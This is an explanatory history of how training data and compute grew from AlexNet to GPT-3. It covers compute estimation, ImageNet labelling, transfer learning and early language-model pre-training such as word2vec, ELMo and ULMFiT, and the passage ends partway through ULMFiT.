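# From AlexNet to GPT-3: the growth of training data and compute, and the three-stage training of AI assistants

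## What is counted: training examples, parameters and compute

In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto published AlexNet, a program for recognising objects in photographs. In 2020, the company OpenAI published GPT-3, a program for continuing text. Both are artificial neural networks, though of different designs. An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure sets from data. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion short pieces of unlabelled text, and its training took several hundred thousand times as much arithmetic.

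Over the same years researchers worked out how to turn a network that continues text into an assistant, such as ChatGPT, that answers requests. They usually pre-train the network on a large body of raw text, then use supervised fine-tuning on written examples of good answers, and then train it further with reinforcement learning based on human judgements of its own answers.

Measuring how fast all this grew, and what effect the growth had, requires counting parameters, training examples and arithmetic operations. These counts depend on conventions, and reading them carelessly can make a figure wrong by a factor of two or more.

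### How a network learns

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a network. A photograph enters the network as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by its own parameters, sums the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer gives the output. *Hardware for Machine Learning* (2016), a survey of chips for neural networks, counts 61 million parameters in AlexNet. The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion.

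The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Improving them requires a measure of error, called the loss. Both AlexNet and GPT-3 assign a probability to every possible answer, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the right one. The loss, which can be thought of as surprise, is 0.69 if the right answer had a probability of one half and 4.6 if it had a probability of one in a hundred. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) averages this quantity over all the positions in a stretch of text, which is what people usually mean by a language model's loss.

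Training lowers the loss by small corrections. In the forward pass the network computes its output and the loss. In the backward pass the training program works back through the layers and computes, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new value = old value − learning rate × (change in loss per unit change in the parameter)

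The learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. AlexNet and GPT-3 both used refinements of this rule. Each such correction of all the parameters is called an update, or training step.

An update normally averages over a batch of examples. AlexNet's batches held 128 images, which makes about 840,000 updates over its whole training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model's batches grew to 3.2 million tokens (the units of text described below). At that size, its 300 billion training tokens make about 94,000 updates. GPT-3's training run was far larger than AlexNet's but had about a ninth as many updates, so the number of updates is a poor guide to the size of a run.

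An epoch is one full pass through a training dataset. AlexNet was trained for about 90 epochs. GPT-3 has no single epoch count because Brown and colleagues drew more heavily on the sources they considered better. The model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of its filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

### Where the learning signal comes from

A loss compares the model's output with a target. For AlexNet, the target was a label from a person who had looked at the photograph and recorded what it showed. Learning from such pairs of input and correct answer is called supervised learning, and each additional example requires more human work.

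In self-supervised learning, a network can also learn to predict one part of the data from the rest. GPT-3 learned this way from text. The training program hides the next word or word fragment, the network assigns probabilities to the candidates, and the correct answer comes from the text itself. Every position in every document becomes a training example without human labelling, so the supply depends on how much good text exists.

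In reinforcement learning the signal is a reward, a number that scores what the network did. It carries less information than a label, because a low score does not show which action would have been better. The network has to try different actions, and training makes the ones that scored well more probable. The reward may come from the result of a game, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017. It may also come from a person's judgement of an answer, or from a program that checks the solution to a mathematics problem.

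Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, in the analysis *AI and Compute* (2018), described the data behind AI progress as "either supervised data or interactive environments". This covers labels and rewards but leaves out the self-supervised signal that OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from two years later.

The meaning of "training example" depends on the system. It is an image for AlexNet and a board position for a Go program. For a language model, it can be a single token or a whole sequence of tokens. GPT-3's training used 300 billion examples if each token counts as one, or about 146 million if each sequence does.

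### Tokens and floating-point operations

Before a language model reads text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Kaplan and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. According to OpenAI's user guide, an English token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word, and the ratio differs in other languages. Kaplan and colleagues counted 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens in one large collection of web pages, or 0.71 words per token. At these ratios, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would correspond to between 210 and 225 billion English words.

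Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training one model. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, in operations per second (FLOP/s), though many papers write "FLOPS" for either. A petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second, and a petaflop/s-day is what a machine running at that speed gets through in a day:

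10^15 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication followed by addition. Some authors and some measuring software count each such pair as one operation. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of training compute figures, counts it as two in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, as chip manufacturers do when they state peak speeds. Mixing the two conventions gives an answer that is half or double the right one.

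### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers have seldom published how much compute a training run used, so outsiders estimate it. Amodei and Hernandez did this in two ways and used AlexNet to illustrate both.

One way to estimate training compute is to count the operations. AlexNet's training set had 1.2 million images, and the network went through it 90 times. A forward pass for one image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, each of which is two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the two together take three times as many as the forward pass alone. Multiplying these numbers gives a total of about 4.9 × 10^17 operations.

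1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

Multiplying these inputs gives 0.0056, slightly more than OpenAI's 0.0054. The 0.75 is evidently rounded, because *Hardware for Machine Learning* puts the forward pass at 724 million multiply-adds, and using that number gives 0.0054.

The other way to estimate training compute is to start from the hardware. The AlexNet paper reports that training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Each had a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second. Chips run below their peak in practice because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed a utilisation of 33%.

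2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two results lie within 10% of each other, which is closer than the method's accuracy would suggest. The main uncertainty is utilisation. Epoch AI measured 30% to 75% on single GPUs and collected reports of 25% (for GPT-3) to 62% for large language models; its current guidance gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs. Amodei and Hernandez warn that an estimate from GPU time can easily be off by a factor of two, and they aimed for their figures as a whole to be right within a factor of 2 to 3. When Epoch AI applied both methods to several models, the answers never differed by more than a factor of 1.7, so the stated margin looks reasonable.

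Both methods count only the compute used to train the final model, which is less than the whole research programme used. Researchers usually train many trial versions first, and Epoch AI recommends leaving these out of the count, partly because hardly anyone reports them.

### The rule for language models

GPT-3 and nearly all large language models since are transformers, a type of network that processes text token by token through large tables of parameters. For these the counting method shrinks to a short rule, which Kaplan and colleagues set out:

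training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. At each layer, the backward pass computes how the loss depends on the layer's parameters, so that training can correct them, and how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue into the layer before. Each of these two computations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 operations, for a total of 6.

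For GPT-3 the rule gives:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP ≈ 3,640 petaflop/s-days

Brown and colleagues calculated that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations, using the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine running steadily at one petaflop/s would need ten years to train GPT-3 and about eight minutes to train AlexNet.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the earlier ones in the text. Brown and colleagues say attention usually accounts for less than 10% of the total in models like theirs. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the omitted fraction is the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the width of the network (how many numbers represent each token inside it). For GPT-3, with 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, that is 1.4%. The fraction grows with the length of the text,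 so the rule is less accurate for models that train on very long documents.

The formula of six times parameters times training examples also fails where a network uses a parameter more than once per example. AlexNet's convolutional layers slide the same small set of parameters across the whole image. According to *Hardware for Machine Learning*, those layers hold only 2.3 million of the network's 61 million parameters but perform 666 million of its 724 million multiply-adds. The formula would therefore understate AlexNet's training compute about twelvefold.

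These calculations now have legal weight in the European Union. The European Commission (2025) describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based method in an annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP and that it carries systemic risk above 10^25. GPT-3's training compute was about three times the lower threshold and about one-thirtieth of the upper one.

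### From two points to a doubling time

Writers on AI usually express the growth of compute as a doubling time, the time a steadily multiplying quantity takes to double. Two models and their dates are enough to compute one. Divide the larger figure by the smaller, find how many doublings make up that ratio (its logarithm to base 2), and divide the elapsed time by the number of doublings:

doubling time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(later compute ÷ earlier compute)

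Training GPT-3 took about 670,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet (3,640 petaflop/s-days compared with 0.0054), which is 19.4 doublings. The AlexNet paper appeared in December 2012 and the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, 89 months later, so compute doubled every 4.6 months on average between the two.

An error of a factor of 3 in either estimate would hardly matter here, because it would change the 19.4 doublings by only 1.6 and leave the doubling time between 4.3 and 5.0 months. The same error matters much more over a short span. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) cite an analysis by Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, published 31 months earlier. Taken at face value, that ratio implies a doubling time of more than four years. If the true ratio were twice as high, the doubling time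 would be 20 months, and if it were half as high, compute would have fallen. Sevilla and colleagues avoid relying on any one pair of models by fitting a trend line to the logarithms of the estimates for more than a hundred systems, though the slope then depends on which systems they include and where they start the line.

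## 2012–2018: From AlexNet to billions of labelled images

Before 2012, most programs that recognised objects in photographs learned only their last step from labelled examples. Researchers designed the earlier steps by hand. A method such as SIFT turned each small patch of an image into a list of numbers describing the directions of the edges in it. A second formula, often the Fisher vector, combined the patch descriptions into a single long list for the whole image. Then a support vector machine used the labels to find a boundary between one category's lists and all the others. The winners of the field's main competition in 2010 and 2011 both used versions of this design, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

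The datasets of the time suited such methods. Programs tested on Caltech 101, an early standard, usually trained on 15 to 30 images per category. The 2010 edition of PASCAL VOC, the leading yearly contest before ImageNet, had 19,737 images of 20 kinds of object. A network with tens of millions of parameters could have memorised collections of that size.

### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups nouns into about 80,000 sets of synonyms, one for each concept. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to find 500 to 1,000 clean photographs for most of these concepts, about 50 million in all. They collected candidates by sending the synonyms to several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the team added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as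 "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per category, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

People had to sort the candidates. The first plan was to use students, and Fei-Fei and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, a set of slides looking back on the project, give the estimate that ended it:

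40,000 categories × 10,000 candidates × 3 checks ÷ 2 images per second = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

Labelling the images would have taken one person 19 years without sleep, so the team used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries contributed. Each worker saw the definition of a category with a set of candidate images, and marked the images that contained the object.

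Workers make mistakes and disagree, especially about narrow categories, so Deng and colleagues varied the number of votes required. At least ten workers voted on a sample of images from each category, and an algorithm used their votes to estimate how reliable any pattern of answers was. Two votes in favour and none against made it 97% probable that an image showed a cat, but only 83% probable that it showed a Burmese cat, so images of Burmese cats needed more votes. Independent checkers reviewed 80 categories and found 99.7% of the accepted images correct. They checked only whether the named object appeared in the image, so a photograph of several objects could pass even if its single label didn't name the main one. Researchers who later re-examined one part of the competition data estimated that more than 6% of its labels were wrong.

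By August 2014 ImageNet held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, well short of the planned 50 million. The yearly competition, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of the categories. Entrants in 2012 received 1,281,167 labelled images for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a program during development) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. An entrant could name five categories for each test image. The top-5 error is the share of images whose true label is not among the five, and the top-1 error is the share whose true label is not the program's first choice.

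### Inside AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the hand-designed steps with a single network that learned to classify images directly from their pixels. The network has eight layers with parameters, five convolutional and three fully connected.

The first convolutional layer slides 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, across the image. A filter is a small grid of parameters that gives a high output wherever the image matches its pattern. After training, this pattern is typically an edge at some angle or a contrast of colours. Each later convolutional layer applies filters to the previous layer's outputs, so it responds to larger and more complicated patterns. After three of the five convolutional layers, a step called max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks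 the grid and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. The fully connected layers, where every value depends on every value in the layer before, then combine the results into 1,000 probabilities, one per category.

The convolutional layers contain only a small share of AlexNet's 60 million parameters, but when Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle layers, the top-1 error rose by about two percentage points.

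Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, with much the same design on a small scale. Making the design work at AlexNet's size took several further choices. One was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function each layer applies to its sums:

output = max(0, input)

Earlier networks commonly used the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that flattens for large inputs. Where the curve is flat, a small change to a parameter hardly changes the output, so training makes only tiny corrections. The ReLU never flattens for positive inputs. In a test, a smaller network reached a 25% training error six times faster with ReLUs than with hyperbolic tangents.

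The other obstacle was memorisation. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels together supply about 12 million bits to fix 60 million parameters. With so little information per parameter, a network can overfit, meaning that it fits the training data closely without learning anything that holds for new photographs. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two main remedies.

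- Image augmentation makes altered copies of the training images. From each picture of 256 by 256 pixels the program cut random squares of 224 by 224, and flipped some of them left to right, which allows 2,048 versions of each photograph. It also varied the colours slightly. The versions overlap heavily, so they are worth far less than 2,048 new photographs, but without them the researchers would have had to use a much smaller network.
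- Dropout sets the output of each unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half, choosing afresh for every training image. A unit then cannot rely on particular other units being present, and has to compute something useful in many combinations. The price was roughly twice as many updates before training settled.

The network did not fit into the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GTX 580, so the researchers put half of it on each of their two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers.

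### The error rates

The organisers had released the test labels of the 2010 competition, so Krizhevsky and colleagues could compare themselves with earlier work on that data. AlexNet had a top-1 error of 37.5% and a top-5 error of 17.0%. The winning entry of 2010 had a top-5 error of 28.2%, and the best result anyone had published since was 25.7%. (The conference's web page for the AlexNet paper still carries an earlier abstract with somewhat higher error rates.)

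In the 2012 competition the runner-up in classification was a team from the University of Tokyo, which used Fisher vectors and linear classifiers.

| Entry | Labelled images used | Top-5 error, 2012 test data |
|---|---|---|
| University of Tokyo | 1.2 million | 26.2% |
| Average of five AlexNets | 1.2 million | 16.4% |
| Average of seven AlexNets, two of them first trained on all of ImageNet | about 15 million | 15.3% |

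With equal training data, AlexNet beat the runner-up by 9.8 percentage points. The more commonly quoted gap, between error rates of 15.3% and 26.2%, includes the benefit of extra data used in the winning entry. Averaging the predictions of several networks accounts for part of the 9.8-point gap. A single AlexNet had an error rate of 18.2% on the validation images, so one network alone would still have won by a wide margin.

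The older, hand-designed methods had nearly stopped improving. The Tokyo team's error rate of 26.2% in 2012 was slightly worse than the 25.8% that won in 2011. The two years are not strictly comparable, because the organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds in between, but the figures show no sign that the older methods were catching up.

### Did AlexNet begin the deep-learning era?

Many histories date the era of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, from AlexNet's victory in September 2012. Sevilla and colleagues argue in an appendix that 2010 fits the evidence better, because earlier networks had the features people associate with AlexNet.

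Researchers had proposed graphics processors for machine learning by 2005 and were training convolutional networks on them by 2006. In 2009 Raina and colleagues used them for a network of 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet had. By 2010 Cireşan and colleagues had built networks with up to nine hidden layers. Their networks beat the previous best results on handwritten digits and later won a traffic-sign recognition competition. In 2010 Mikolov and colleagues beat all competitors on a language task based on the *Wall Street Journal*.

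Speech recognition provides the best evidence for the earlier date, because the whole field changed its methods. Researchers at a 2009 workshop called for deep networks to overcome the field's difficulties, and by early 2012 four leading speech laboratories wrote in a joint paper that they shared the view that such networks would bring major advances. Both events came before the ImageNet result. The appendix is less convincing on model size. One of its examples from the early 2000s is Viola and Jones's object detector, which uses a cascade of simple classifiers and no deep network.

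In computer vision, however, Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a turning point, and their record of the competition's entries strongly supports this. The competition drew 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. In 2014, almost all of the 36 teams did. The winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013 and, according to Fei-Fei and Deng, to 3% in 2016.

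Vision researchers changed methods with AlexNet, some time after speech researchers had begun to do so and several years after the main techniques existed. Sevilla and colleagues find almost the same trend in training compute whether they start it in 2010 or 2012, so the choice of starting year makes little difference to measurements of growth.

### Reusing ImageNet networks for tasks with little data

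Few tasks come with a million labelled images, but training in two stages can help. The two AlexNets that started on all of ImageNet were first trained on 15 million images in 22,000 categories, which is called pre-training, and then on the competition's 1.2 million images, which is called fine-tuning. Within two years, researchers had shown that fine-tuning could use a far smaller dataset and a different task.

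In *DeCAF* (2013), Donahue, Jia and colleagues at Berkeley tried the simplest version. They trained a copy of AlexNet on ImageNet and then kept its parameters fixed. They ran the images of a new task through the network, recorded the outputs of one of its last layers, and trained a simple classifier on those outputs. With 30 training images per category on Caltech 101, the classifier was 86.9% accurate, against 84.3% for the best earlier method in their comparison. The features the network had learned for one set of categories worked for another without being redesigned by hand.

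Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) built R-CNN, a system for object detection, which means finding every object in a picture and drawing a box around it. Drawing boxes takes people much longer than assigning labels, so the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC had only about 5,700 training images with boxes. R-CNN picks out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object, resizes each to fit a network trained on ImageNet, runs it through that network, and classifies the output. Detectors are scored by mean average precision, which is out of 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. Training the network further on regions from PASCAL VOC raised R-CNN's score on the 2007 edition by 8 points to 54.2. The best-known earlier type of detector, which used hand-designed features, scored 33.7.

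Neither result showed which parts of a network carry over to a new task. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split the 1,000 ImageNet categories into two halves and trained a network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, gave the remaining layers random values, and trained the new network on the other half of the categories. They varied the number of copied layers to measure how general each layer was.

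When the copied layers were frozen, the first two transferred with almost no loss of accuracy. Copying more layers reduced accuracy for two reasons. The upper layers had become specialised in the original categories. Neighbouring layers had also adapted to each other during training, and training new upper layers did not restore that arrangement, so accuracy fell even when the middle layers were copied into a new network for the same categories. Fine-tuning the copied layers removed both problems, and the resulting networks were on average 1.6 points more accurate than networks trained from random values. Pre-training helped even though the second half of ImageNet already had more than 600,000 training images.

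### From 300 million images to 3.5 billion

Networks grew deeper after 2012, but the data for pre-training hardly changed. In 2017, Fei-Fei and Deng noted that most work still used the one million images from the ImageNet competition, though the full dataset had some 15 million. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) examined the effect of a much larger dataset.

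Google researchers used JFT-300M, an internal collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. Software, rather than people, labelled the images using signals such as web page text and user behaviour. The researchers estimated that about 20% of the labels were wrong. Training ResNet-101, a 101-layer network, on the collection took two months with 50 graphics processors.

Pre-training on JFT-300M and then fine-tuning on ImageNet raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%. On COCO, a dataset for object detection, a network pre-trained on both collections scored 37.4, compared with 34.3 for one pre-trained on ImageNet alone. To see how the gain depended on quantity, Sun and colleagues also pre-trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Detection scores rose with the logarithm of the number of images:

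score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of images)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the task and the network. Every tenfold increase in data adds the same amount, *b*, to the score. Going from 10 million to 100 million images takes 90 million new images, and the next equal gain takes another 900 million.

The researchers used each network as it stood after four passes through its own subset, so the network with 10 million images had seen 40 million in total, counting repeats, and the one with 300 million had seen 1.2 billion. The curve therefore does not separate the effect of more varied images from the effect of more training. It may also understate the benefit of the data, because the gains depended on the size of the network. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey, treats the published gains from such datasets as a lower bound.

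More categories, however, seem to have contributed little. *How much data do you need?* (2024), a study of dataset sizes, describes a further test in which Sun and colleagues kept only the 941 labels that match ImageNet categories. The benefit came from the additional images rather than the additional labels.

Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook extended this approach in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018). They collected 3.5 billion public Instagram photographs and used their hashtags as labels, keeping about 17,000 hashtags. Hashtags are poor labels, since people tag things that are not visible in the picture and leave out much that is. Even so, adding more errors reduced the network's accuracy only slightly. When the researchers replaced 10% of the hashtags with random ones, accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point, and when they replaced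 25%, it fell by about two.

Their largest network, with 829 million parameters, reached a top-1 accuracy of 85.4% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, the highest published at the time. For this result, the researchers pre-trained it on part of the collection, about 940 million images with 1,500 hashtags chosen to match ImageNet's categories. The broader set of 17,000 hashtags worked better when the target task had more categories, so the choice of labels mattered as well as the number of images. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* points out that Mahajan and colleagues found the same logarithmic growth as Sun and colleagues, and that network size again limited the gains.

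### When pre-training stops helping

*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) showed that an object detector could become just as accurate without ImageNet pre-training, although earlier results had suggested that vision systems should always begin with ImageNet or something larger. The researchers trained the same detector from ImageNet parameters and from random ones on COCO, which has about 118,000 training images with hand-drawn boxes and outlines. The randomly started detector was behind at first, but it caught up with two to three times as many updates and a suitable method for keeping the values inside the network in range.

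Earlier comparisons had given the pre-trained detector and the one trained from scratch the same short training schedule, which favoured the pre-trained one because it had already made many passes over a million images. Much of the accuracy that pre-training seemed to add on COCO could therefore be matched by training longer without it. The two detectors also scored almost the same, 26.0 and 25.9, when trained on 10,000 images, a tenth of the data. With only 1,000 images, however, the pre-trained detector scored 9.9 and the other about 3.5.

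Pre-training is still useful for most tasks, because most have data on the scale of that last comparison. But enlarging a labelled collection has limited benefit for detection. A label for a whole picture does not show where the object is, and He and colleagues noted that even very large collections had improved detection on COCO only modestly. They thought that collecting data for the target task can be a better use of effort than enlarging a general set of labelled pictures when the aim is to locate objects.

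### Why human labelling limited growth

Under ImageNet's planning assumptions, one candidate image in ten is right, and three people check each candidate at two images per second each. A clean image therefore takes about 15 seconds of human attention. At that rate, 3.5 billion images would take about 7,300 years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year. Under the logarithmic rule, the next equal gain in accuracy would require ten times as much work.

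More detailed labels take even more work. For the detection part of the ImageNet competition, the organisers needed to know which of 200 kinds of object appeared in each of about 400,000 images, or the answers to 80 million yes-or-no questions. They reduced the number of questions by asking about broad groups first. If a picture contained no animals, for example, they didn't need to ask about cats. People still had to draw boxes around the objects.

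The largest collections grew only because their makers stopped paying people to label each image. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) continues the series with JFT-3B, which has nearly 3 billion images with noisy labels from a semi-automatic process. Fei-Fei and Deng had warned that machine-made datasets could only match the best algorithms of their time. The experiments with hashtags and web signals avoided that limit because their labels came indirectly from people who had described the pictures for their own purposes. Such descriptions exist only for some pictures and name only what people chose to mention, and the companies that owned the largest collections did not release them. GPT-3 did not need such descriptions because it learned to predict text.

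## 2013–2019: Pre-training language models on unlabelled text

Training a model to predict hidden words in raw text needs no human labels, because the text contains the answers. In 2013 researchers used this exercise to learn a list of numbers for each word. By 2019 they were using it to train whole networks with as many as 11 billion parameters.

### Two ways to hide a word

For a text of N tokens, a language model's loss, its average surprise at each next token, is:

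loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁), summed over k = 1 to N

Here tₖ is the token at position k, and p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave it after reading the tokens before it. Take the sentence "The cat drank milk", count each word as one token, and suppose that a half-trained model gives these invented probabilities:

| Text so far | Actual next word | Probability | Loss |
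|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The | cat | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The cat | drank | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The cat drank | milk | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The four losses add up to 10.13, so the average is 2.53. If an update raises the probability of "milk" to 0.60, the average falls to 2.43. Papers of the period often report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. An average loss of 2.53 gives a perplexity of about 12.6, which means the predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 12.6 equally likely words.

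Parameters that capture grammar lower this loss, because grammar rules out most continuations. Parameters that capture facts, such as what cats usually drink, also lower it. Given enough text, the network therefore learns much more than spelling and word order.

BERT, a model that Google researchers published in 2018, learned from a different exercise. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and hides most of them, and the network predicts the chosen tokens from the words on both sides:

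loss = −(1/M) × Σ ln p(chosen token | the altered text), summed over the M chosen tokens

With "drank" hidden, the network receives "The cat … milk", and the word "milk" might raise the probability of "drank" from 0.05 to 0.30. Using the words on both sides suits tasks where the whole text is available from the start, such as classifying a review. But a passage of 512 tokens gives only about 77 predictions to learn from, whereas next-token prediction gives one at every position. Predicting hidden words also doesn't train the network to write a text from beginning to end. Because the marker that stands for a hidden word never occurs in real tasks, the program leaves a tenth of the tokens chosen for prediction unchanged and replaces another tenth with random words.

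### Word vectors

Many earlier language programs stored each word as a separate entry in a list, with nothing to show that "cat" is closer in meaning to "dog" than to "carburettor". A word vector instead represents a word as a few hundred numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. Neural networks could already learn such vectors, but slowly. One recurrent network took about eight weeks to train on 320 million words with a single processor.

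Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, removed the non-linear hidden layer, which accounted for most of the arithmetic. Their method, word2vec, has two versions. One averages the vectors of the four words before and the four words after a gap, and predicts the missing word. The other, called skip-gram, takes one word and predicts its neighbours:

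p(neighbour | word) = exp(score of the neighbour) ÷ sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

The score is the product of two vectors, one for each word. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and later language models also use it to produce their output. Summing over a million words for every prediction would be too slow, so the researchers arranged the vocabulary as a tree and computed only the branches that led to the right word.

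They tested the vectors on 19,544 questions of the form "what is to *small* as *biggest* is to *big*?" The program subtracts the vector of "big" from that of "biggest", adds the vector of "small", and finds the word with the nearest vector. The best skip-gram vectors, which had 1,000 numbers per word and were trained on 6 billion words of Google News, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly. The best earlier published vectors in the comparison, trained on 320 million words, reached 24.6%. Skip-gram was also more accurate when trained on the same text as the recurrent network. It answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar, compared with 9% and 36% for the recurrent network.

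More text helped most when the vectors were large. With 50 numbers per word, going from 24 million to 783 million words of text raised accuracy on a simpler set of questions from 13.4% to 23.2%. With 600 numbers, the same increase in text raised it from 24.0% to 50.4%. Mikolov and colleagues concluded that vector size and the amount of text have to increase together. Researchers later expressed this idea as formulas for whole language models. In a follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) added phrases such as "Air Canada". They reached 72% on a test of phrase analogies with 33 billion words of text, compared with 66% with 6 billion.

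Word vectors spread quickly because anyone could download them and put them into the first layer of another network. Every later layer still had to learn from labelled examples. Each word also had only one vector, so "play" had the same numbers in a sentence about baseball as in one about Broadway.

### Pre-training the layers above the words

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time, updating a running summary, called its hidden state, at every step. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network designed to preserve information over longer stretches. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) pre-trained an entire LSTM on unlabelled text and used the resulting parameters as the starting point for a labelled task. They tried two pre-training tasks, predicting the next word and reproducing a document after reading it to the end.

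Their main test was to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews on the website IMDb, using 25,000 labelled reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones. An LSTM that started from random parameters got 13.5% wrong. Pre-training on next-word prediction reduced the error to 7.64% (the paper's text gives 8.98%, but its table and later papers give 7.64%). Pre-training on reproducing documents reduced it to 7.24%, slightly below the previous record of 7.42%. The pre-trained network was also much easier to train, because the one that started from random parameters became unstable when the researchers enlarged it.

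Results on a smaller set of reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, with about 8,500 training sentences, show more clearly where the gain came from. Pre-training on those sentences alone left the error unchanged at 20.3%. When Dai and Le added 7.9 million unlabelled film reviews from Amazon, the error fell to 16.7%. Only one of seven competing methods did better, although all seven had used labels for 215,154 additional phrases. Unlabelled text could therefore replace many labels, at least when it closely resembled the text of the task.

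Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, used more general text. Their system, ELMo, contains one LSTM that predicts each next word and another that runs backwards and predicts each previous word. They trained both for ten epochs on about 30 million sentences. ELMo then turns each word of a new sentence into three vectors, one from each layer of the network, and every task learns how to mix them:

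vector for a word = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

The h's are the three vectors, the s's are weights that add up to 1, and γ scales the result. The first LSTM layer carried more information about grammar and the second more about meaning, so different tasks benefited from different mixtures. The vectors for "play" now depended on the sentence the word appeared in.

Researchers kept the pre-trained network's parameters fixed and fed its vectors into the specialised network they already used for each labelled task. Adding the vectors reduced errors by between 6% and 25% on six tasks, setting a new record on each. On SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the F1 score rose from 81.1 to 85.8 out of 100. F1 is higher when an answer contains more of the right words and fewer extra ones. On a task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence, the network with ELMo did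 about as well with 1% of the labelled data as the network without it did with 10%.

### ULMFiT's three stages

ELMo still needed a separate design for every task. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, wanted to reuse a whole language model, as vision researchers reused networks trained on ImageNet. Earlier attempts had often failed because the network overfitted the small labelled dataset and lost what it had learned from the larger text. Their method, ULMFiT, trains one LSTM in three stages:

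1. General text. The network learns to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, 103 million words in all.
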